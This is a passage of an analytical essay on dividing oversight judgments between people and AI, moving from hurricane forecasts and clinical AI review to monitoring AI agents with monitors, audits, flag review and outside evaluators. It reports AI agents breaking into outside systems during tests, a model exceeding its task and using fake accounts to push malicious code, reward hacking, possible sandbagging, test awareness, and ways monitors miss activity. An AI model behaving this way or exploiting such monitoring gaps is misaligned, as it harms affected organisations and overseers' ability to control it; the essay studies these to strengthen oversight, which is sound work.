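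The gap was still there in 2026. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that by September 6 the model had beaten the official track forecasts by up to 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

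The Center's average track error would have been smaller if it had published the model's forecast unchanged. But officials order evacuations based on these forecasts, and a track that jumps back and forth every six hours is hard to act on. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually, and Lowry writes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so.

When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error overall, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on a shift to the east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner and had been steadier about the timing.

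Consistency alone is a weak reason to keep people in charge of the track, because a computer could also smooth a forecast, for instance by averaging the model's last few runs. Dan Brown, the Center's head of operations, gave a better reason in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to determine the storm's current structure, which he said an algorithm does not do. They also decide which models to trust for each storm.

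Nobody has shown that these judgments improve the track forecast now that the model is so good. The Center could test this by scoring a smoothed version of the model's track alongside the official forecast for a season. If the smoothed version were more accurate, specialists could use the model's track unless live data contradicted it, and spend more time on storm strength and warnings.

### What a reviewer needs

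A reviewer can't correct a mistake that she would have made herself. In the skin study, questions that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for doctors too. The doctors initially got 27% of the questions wrong when the AI was right, and 48% when the AI was wrong. They failed to correct 61 of the AI's mistakes. In 44 of those cases they had been wrong from the start, and in the other 17 they had switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Automation bias therefore explains less than a third of the missed mistakes, and a hospital that eliminated it would still miss nearly half of the AI's errors.

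The same principle applies when AI systems check each other. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies improved treatment plans by about 2.6 percentage points more than a model reviewing its own work, presumably because different models make somewhat different mistakes. The quality of the final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models, and adding a weak reviewer could make the plans worse.

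A person is most likely to make different mistakes from the machine when she has different information. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) gives an example that fits the sepsis software. Two patients can have identical readings at one moment while one is recovering and the other is getting worse. Software that looks only at the latest readings gives both the same prediction, but a nurse who has watched them all night can tell which one is getting worse.

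Designers can also supply a second source of information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

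This is encouraging, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no reason to expect the other models to make the same ones. Natural mistakes could be harder to catch this way, because models trained on similar text may all get the same facts wrong. The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the general accuracy figure.

Reviewers also need time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research finding that people defer more to AI when its answer is harder to verify. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's spent more than 11 minutes on each case. Checking 1,000 cases at that pace would take about 190 hours. A hospital that allows one minute per case can't assume its reviewers will do as well as the doctors in the trial.

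To learn when to overrule a machine, people have to find out whether they were right. Forecasters find out within days. The doctors in the skin study never learned whether the AI's answers were correct, and doctors in practice may wait months to find out, if they ever do. Without this feedback, a reviewer has little basis for deciding how far to trust the AI or herself. But feedback isn't enough, since forecasters get plenty of it and still predict tracks less accurately than the model.

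The hospital needs feedback too. If the software makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches 12, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 59%. Planting known errors among the cases would give a more precise figure and let her learn from the ones she missed. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

The planted errors would have to be rare and realistic. In the experiments with mammograms and ChatGPT, between 30% and 50% of the suggestions were wrong once the errors began. Reviewers have good reason to become suspicious when they see so many mistakes, so people may catch an even smaller share when a real system is wrong once in a hundred cases. But the planted mistakes could also have been more convincing than natural ones, which would make people seem worse at catching errors than they are.

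### Explanations

Explanations often make an AI's wrong answers more persuasive, though they should help a reviewer if they let her see where the AI went wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the harm. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations did not reliably improve results when the person and the AI were about equally accurate.

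The doctors in the skin study judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one passage supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. A passage about the right disease or drug could seem to support the AI's answer without showing that it was correct.

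The doctors had good reason to rely on the sources. The AI was right on 93% of the questions where most doctors thought a passage supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. Following a well-supported answer was usually the better choice, but it left them unlikely to catch the remaining mistakes. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random, so the passages may not have caused the whole difference.

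Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that show the doctor when a search found little useful evidence, or whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. This would give the doctor a reason to doubt the answer as well as reasons to accept it.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Sokol and colleagues argue that most decision-support tools present doctors with a ready-made conclusion, which competes with their own reasoning. One remedy is to have the doctor decide first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Even physicians did this, and they deferred especially strongly when the AI's explanation came first.

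Deferring less to the AI doesn't always improve decisions. Everett and colleagues found that doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored three points higher overall than doctors who judged first, a difference that could easily be chance. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. The AI was better than the doctors at these cases, so they usually gained by following it. Judging first makes more sense when the person is at least as good as the AI, or when the AI's rare mistakes would be disastrous.

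People who answer before seeing the AI's choice still sometimes give up a correct answer. Every doctor in the skin study answered first, and they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers they had given when the AI was wrong. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues also answered first. After consulting the AI, they did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases and better in 36%.

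The AI has to judge independently as well. Doctors who went first in that trial pasted their diagnoses into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A doctor might take such agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating her own diagnoses. A hospital can prevent this by withholding her diagnoses from the AI until it has recorded its own.

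Once both answers are recorded, the hospital can focus on the cases where the doctor and the AI disagree. In the skin study, exactly one of the two was right in 219 cases. The doctors' final answer was right in 141 of these (64%), while always following the AI would have been right in 171 (78%). The hospital could instead send disagreements to a second doctor, as many breast screening programmes do when two radiologists differ. This would do better than always following the AI only if the second doctor got more than 78% of them right.

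## Which oversight judgments should stay with people

A hospital can send a few disagreements a day to a second doctor, but a company cannot have a person review each of the thousands of actions its AI agents take every day. (AI agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.) Companies therefore use AI-assisted oversight, in which people supervise AI systems with the help of other AI that filters, summarises or judges what those systems do.

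Oversight involves several judgments, and a company can divide each one differently between people and AI. Suppose a company uses agents to maintain its software, and one deletes some backup files.

| Judgment | In this case |
|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Which files may an agent delete without permission? |
| Choosing what to examine | Does any person or monitor look at this deletion? |
| Summarising it | What did the agent do, and what led up to it? |
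| Judging the case | Did the deletion break the rules? |
| Deciding the response | Should the company stop the agent, restrict its access or let it continue? |
| Testing the overseers | How often does the monitor miss deletions like this one? |
| Answering for the result | Who explains the loss to customers and pays for it? |

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) distinguishes doing a piece of work from having the authority to act on it. An AI critic may find a flaw in an experiment without having the authority to stop it. Whoever selects the evidence can also shape a decision without having the final say. If a manager reads only an AI's summary of the deletion, the AI may have most of the influence over the decision even though the manager has the authority to make it.

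### Who makes these judgments now

GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development* describes an experiment in which AI agents designed and ran their own studies of a safety research problem and closed nearly all of a performance gap. People still defined the problem and decided how to score the results.

People are less likely to require approval for each of an agent's actions as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less may be a sensible response to a better agent, but these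 figures don't show whether people caught the mistakes that remained.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work. Most accepted AI that produces work under their oversight. They were more willing to let it make decisions on mentally demanding tasks, which are probably also the hardest to check.

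AI companies do much of their monitoring of internal AI agents after the agents have acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that AI monitors read transcripts of what agents have done and flag suspicious ones. People then judge the flagged transcripts and choose a response. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended monitoring to most internal use of its advanced agents.

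Monitors usually read an agent's actions and written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that these may reveal less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic has therefore started running monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

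People outside the companies also examine some of this work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees.

### Six questions for each judgment

The evidence on pilots, doctors and plant operators suggests six questions for deciding who should make a judgment:

1. Can anyone undo the harm if the judgment is wrong? If so, the company can afford to try the cheaper overseer and learn from its mistakes.
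2. Can anyone check the answer? A person can look up whether a file still exists, but not how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tried.
3. Would an AI overseer share the errors of the AI it watches? If both learned the same false fact, the overseer will probably approve work that relies on it.
4. Is there time for a person to decide? If not, the choice is between an automatic response and none.
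5. Can people stay in practice? A reviewer who almost never sees a harmful action may not recognise one.
6. Does the decision need authority? Accuracy alone can't settle who may impose a risk on other people.

The table gives short answers, along with the division of work that they support.

| Judgment | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Can anyone check it? | Would AI share the errors? | Time for a person? | Can people stay in practice? | Needs authority? | Who should do it |
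|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Slowly | Partly | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | People |
| Choosing what to examine | Often not | By random audit | Possibly | For a sample | Yes | For the rules on coverage | Both |
| Summarising | Yes, if the record survives | Yes, against the record | Possibly | Rarely | By reading some full records | No | AI |
| Judging a case | Sometimes | Often | Possibly | For flagged cases | With planted cases | For serious cases | Both |
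| Deciding the response | Stopping, usually; releasing, often not | Later | Possibly | For releases | With drills | For releases | AI may stop, people release |
| Testing the overseers | Slowly | Partly | Probably | Yes | Yes | To act on the results | Both, with outsiders |
| Answering for the result | Partly, by compensation | By an inquiry | Not relevant | Yes | Yes | Yes | People |

### Ten thousand actions a day

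Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 100 of which are harmful. An AI monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

People need about 20 hours to review the 590 flags at two minutes each. Reading all 10,000 actions would take about 333 hours, so the monitor makes human review feasible. However, it misses five harmful actions, and only about one flag in six is correct.

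The reviewers may let more harm through than the monitor. If they recognise 80% of the harmful actions among the flags, they approve the other 19, which brings the daily total to 24 with the 5 that the monitor misses. A monitor that missed nothing would lower the total only to 20, while reviewers who recognised 95% would lower it to about 10. In this example, giving reviewers more time or better evidence could be a much better use of resources than improving the monitor.

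The company could also check a random sample of the actions that the monitor didn't flag. If people read 200 of them, which takes nearly seven hours, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the five misses is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{200}{9{,}410}\right)^5 \approx 0.10$$

They would need to read about 1,200 to have an even chance, so a random audit is a poor way to catch the day's misses.

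Auditing a sample is much better at revealing that a monitor has stopped working. If someone turned the monitor off by accident, all 100 harmful actions would go unflagged, and a sample of 200 would have about an 87% chance of including one. If the monitor's detection rate fell to 50%, the chance would be about 66% on the first day and 96% within three days. These figures assume that the auditors recognise any harmful action they read.

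Harmful actions are probably much rarer than in this example. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor would still raise about 500 flags a day, and usually at most one of them would be correct. Reviewers would spend nearly all their time dismissing false alarms, so the company could plant known harmful actions among the flags to keep the reviewers in practice.

Outsiders can't yet fill in the table for a real company. GovAI found that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful behaviour. Anthropic doesn't publish how many of these transcripts reach a person, and later filters may discard some. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but employees may notice only obvious cases, so the monitor could still miss subtle ones.

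GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and how long it takes to detect an attack. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes public measures of how well people and monitors oversee agents, and it includes a first set of the company's own figures.

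### Setting the standard

People should decide which harms are acceptable, what agents may do and how sensitive the monitor should be, because accuracy figures can't settle these choices. People also have time to argue about them, since a standard can apply for months.

AI can still draft rules, look for contradictions and list cases that the rules don't cover. It may know more than the people who approve the rules. An agent that has worked on thousands of software systems might recognise that a harmless-looking command is dangerous when a manager's rule would allow it. That knowledge is a good reason to ask AI for advice about consequences, but it doesn't give AI the right to decide which consequences other people should accept.

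People should set the standards for risks to the public, and someone outside the AI company, such as a regulator, should approve them. Anthropic sets thresholds for its own models, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company may have honest reasons for revising a threshold, but if it also writes and applies that threshold, it can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

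AI could set some technical standards. If everyone agrees that agents should never lose data that the company can't restore, AI could decide which commands require a backup first, and engineers could measure whether losses fell. The case for having people set a standard weakens as its goal becomes less controversial and its results become easier to measure.

### Choosing what to examine

AI should do most of the screening, but people should decide what the screening must cover and draw a random sample themselves. Anthropic's search for cases where its models had broken into outside systems during tests shows why both are necessary.

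Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company identified three incidents after AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while gathering material for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for review. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. At two minutes per transcript, reviewing the 9.2 million would have taken people about 300,000 hours, or roughly 170 years of full-time work for one person.

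The wider search is reassuring, but it relied on the initial scan to find the right transcripts and on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models. Reviewing a random sample of the 98% of transcripts that the scan set aside would test the scan. People could also read some of the transcripts that Claude cleared.

Monitoring can also fail because it doesn't cover the activity. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer, and better reviewers wouldn't have helped.

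OpenAI was not yet running its current monitor in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Someone should keep a list of every system where agents work and check that each one sends records to a monitor. Auditors should draw their sample from the original records, because the monitor's own log won't show activity that the monitor didn't receive.

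A manager might object that the audit in the example takes seven hours a day and usually finds nothing, while reviewers are missing 19 harmful actions among the flags. Once the monitor has a long record of working well, the company could reasonably audit less and give the time to reviewers. It should audit more after installing a new model, a new monitor or a new kind of agent, because the old record may no longer apply.

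### Summarising what happened

Companies can hand most summarising to AI. As long as the full record still exists, a person can check each statement in a summary against it and correct any errors. No staff could read everything themselves. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) calculates that reading Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would be like reading *War and Peace* more than a million times, even if each were short.

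A summary may be accurate but leave out the important fact, such as a warning that the agent read before it deleted the files. As with AI-written treatment plans, such omissions are hard to notice without reading the original. Summaries should therefore link each statement to the record, and people should read the relevant records themselves before serious decisions. They should also read some ordinary cases from beginning to end, which would keep them in practice and show how often summaries leave out something important.

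Summaries of a model's internal activity are harder to check, because the original is a list of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that produces such summaries using two language models. One turns the numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from it. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

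Both parts of the tool start as copies of the model they are meant to explain, so they might share its blind spots. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Even so, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed someone was testing it but didn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods, which is a sensible requirement for any summary that nobody can compare with the original.

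Another approach is to have AI produce evidence that people can reproduce. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes an assistant that turns a question about a model into computer code. To find out whether a model deliberately does worse on tests, the code would:

1. Generate a set of tasks.
2. Give the model each task with and without a label saying that it is a safety test.
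3. Score the answers from 0 to 10.
4. Report a problem if the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

A person could read the code, change it and run it again. But in this example another AI scores the answers, so someone still has to check a sample of the scores. Steinhardt's proposal is a research plan, and the assistant would have to work in practice before companies could rely on it.

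Zheng and colleagues' point about influence is the best argument against letting AI write summaries at all, since a biased summary could skew every later decision. A company should return summarising to people for any kind of case where samples show that omissions from the AI's summaries would have changed the outcome.

### Judging a case

AI should clear most routine actions, and people should judge serious or disputed ones. A human reviewer is most useful when she has information that the AI monitor lacks. For example, she could ask the engineer who started the agent whether he wanted it to delete the backups, while a monitor that reads only the transcript would have to guess.

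Different monitors can also provide different information. Goodfire studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Monitors of the model's internal activity caught some cases that monitors of its written reasoning missed.

In the example, if a second monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, the five misses would fall to about one every four days. The number of flags would rise from 590 to about 1,065, which would take more than 35 hours to review. If the second monitor missed exactly the same actions as the first, it would catch nothing new. A company should measure how much two monitors' mistakes overlap before paying for both.

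Zheng and colleagues argue that human approval is real only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks and overrule the recommendation. Two minutes may be enough to review a file deletion but not a long series of changes to a model's training. The company could have reviewers sort flags quickly and give the difficult ones much more time.

In many trials, AI alone did better than doctors who checked its answers. AI monitors may likewise come to judge flags better than human reviewers do. The company can test this by planting cases with known answers. If reviewers add more mistakes than they remove, the company should let AI judge that kind of case, provided the harm is reversible and a random audit continues.

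When an action could do lasting damage, average accuracy isn't enough to decide who should judge it. An AI judge that is right 99% of the time might always miss the same kind of harmful action. A person who is right less often could still be worth keeping if she catches some of the harmful actions the AI misses. Planting test cases among the real ones would show whether she does, but only for the kinds of harm someone thought to include.

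### Deciding the response

AI should be allowed to pause an agent or restrict its access immediately, but people should decide whether to let it continue. People can usually undo a pause, but they may not be able to undo what the agent does if it continues. Zheng and colleagues likewise suggest delegating routine, reversible actions widely and requiring stronger authorisation for costly or irreversible ones.

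The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute describes monitoring as a way to trigger either automatic safeguards or human review. The right choice depends on how quickly the harm would happen. A person has time to decide if a monitor alerts staff a day before a breach, but may not if it detects an agent deleting files, which can take a second.

People could keep making most decisions about releases in a reasonable amount of time. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that only about 0.8% of agents' actions on Anthropic's public platform appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have about 80 irreversible ones. If two people each reviewed all 80, they would spend about five hours in total, far less than the 20 hours needed for the flags. The share may be higher among agents that work on a company's own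 systems, and someone has to identify the irreversible actions correctly.

In the example, pausing every flagged action would stop 95 harmful actions and 495 harmless ones. Suppose reviewers release everything they consider harmless, and wrongly hold 2% of the harmless actions. They would release about 485 harmless actions, but also the 19 harmful ones they fail to recognise. This review is worthwhile only if one harmful action does less damage than about 26 needless stops. For irreversible actions, the company could require two people to approve a release. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 4 of the 95 harmful actions would be released instead of 19.

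Anthropic has used a similar division for larger decisions. It reports pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built an automated monitor for them. It has resumed most of the training, but some environments remain closed until people can review them.

Automatic pauses can cause harm too. An agent that stops halfway through repairing a hospital's computer system might leave it worse than before. Staff may also turn the pauses off if hundreds of false alarms a day interrupt their work. Engineers should decide in advance what counts as a safe stop for each task, and where possible the monitor should block only the suspicious action. If no safe stop exists, the agent shouldn't start the task without a person's approval.

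A company could also let AI release some flagged actions. If people had approved the same kind of action thousands of times without harm, AI could approve the next one. The AI should not extend that authority to new kinds of action by itself.

### Testing the overseers

People and AI should both test the monitors and reviewers, and some of the people should come from outside the company so that whoever built the monitor doesn't also decide whether it works.

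AI may already be better than people at finding some weaknesses. Anthropic set out to build an automated system that matched or exceeded hundreds of outside testers at finding ways past the company's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it compared the two and met this goal in October 2026. This is a strong objection to leaving the search for weaknesses to people, but people still have to decide which failures matter, whether the tests resemble real use and what to do about the results.

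AI is less suited to be the only judge of its own developer's safety case. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review could find a calculation error or a gap in the argument, but Claude might share any blind spots the assessment was meant to find in Claude models.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from automated research was very low, but concluded that the report did not adequately support this.

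In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict in October on the danger that Anthropic's models might act against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. But they considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. These doubts matter more than the agreement about the current level of risk, because safety that rests on limited ability will not last as models improve.

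Having two organisations examine the same evidence can reveal uncertainty that one might leave out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute published its own report, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were in a test. This matters because only improved training would give a reason to expect better behaviour outside tests.

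Outside assessors still depend on the companies they assess. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. But any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

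Closer access has not fully solved this problem. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it didn't change or remove any of their conclusions. METR's embedded team has more access and more freedom to publish, yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgment about evidence they can't see.

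A government could reduce this dependence by giving assessors a legal right to the evidence and letting a public body read the redacted parts. People could do less of the testing if AI systems from unrelated developers repeatedly found everything that human testers found. Someone independent would still have to choose those systems and confirm that the company gave them complete records.

### Answering for the result

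People should answer for what AI systems do, because an AI can't compensate anyone, lose a licence or justify itself to voters. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes giving every piece of AI output a named human owner. This rule is simple and would stop staff from treating a mistake as nobody's responsibility. Bara has not tested whether the rule improves results, and acknowledges that checking becomes harder to justify as AI gets better.

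Feeling responsible might make people more careful about what they delegate. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey of Microsoft developers, those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act for them. But the survey measured what developers said they would accept, so it doesn't show that those who felt more accountable checked the work any better.

Naming an owner can also create the kind of scapegoat that Elish described. A reviewer with 590 flags and two minutes for each should not take the blame for the five harmful actions that the monitor never showed her. She can answer for whether she followed the procedure and reported problems. The executive who decided how many reviewers to hire, which systems to monitor and when to release a model should answer for those choices, and the company should pay for the harm.

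This assignment should stay the same as AI improves, though what people answer for could change. If AI judged nearly every case, no employee could sensibly take responsibility for each decision. An executive could still answer for putting the AI in charge, for the tests used to justify that choice and for how quickly the company acted when an audit found a problem.
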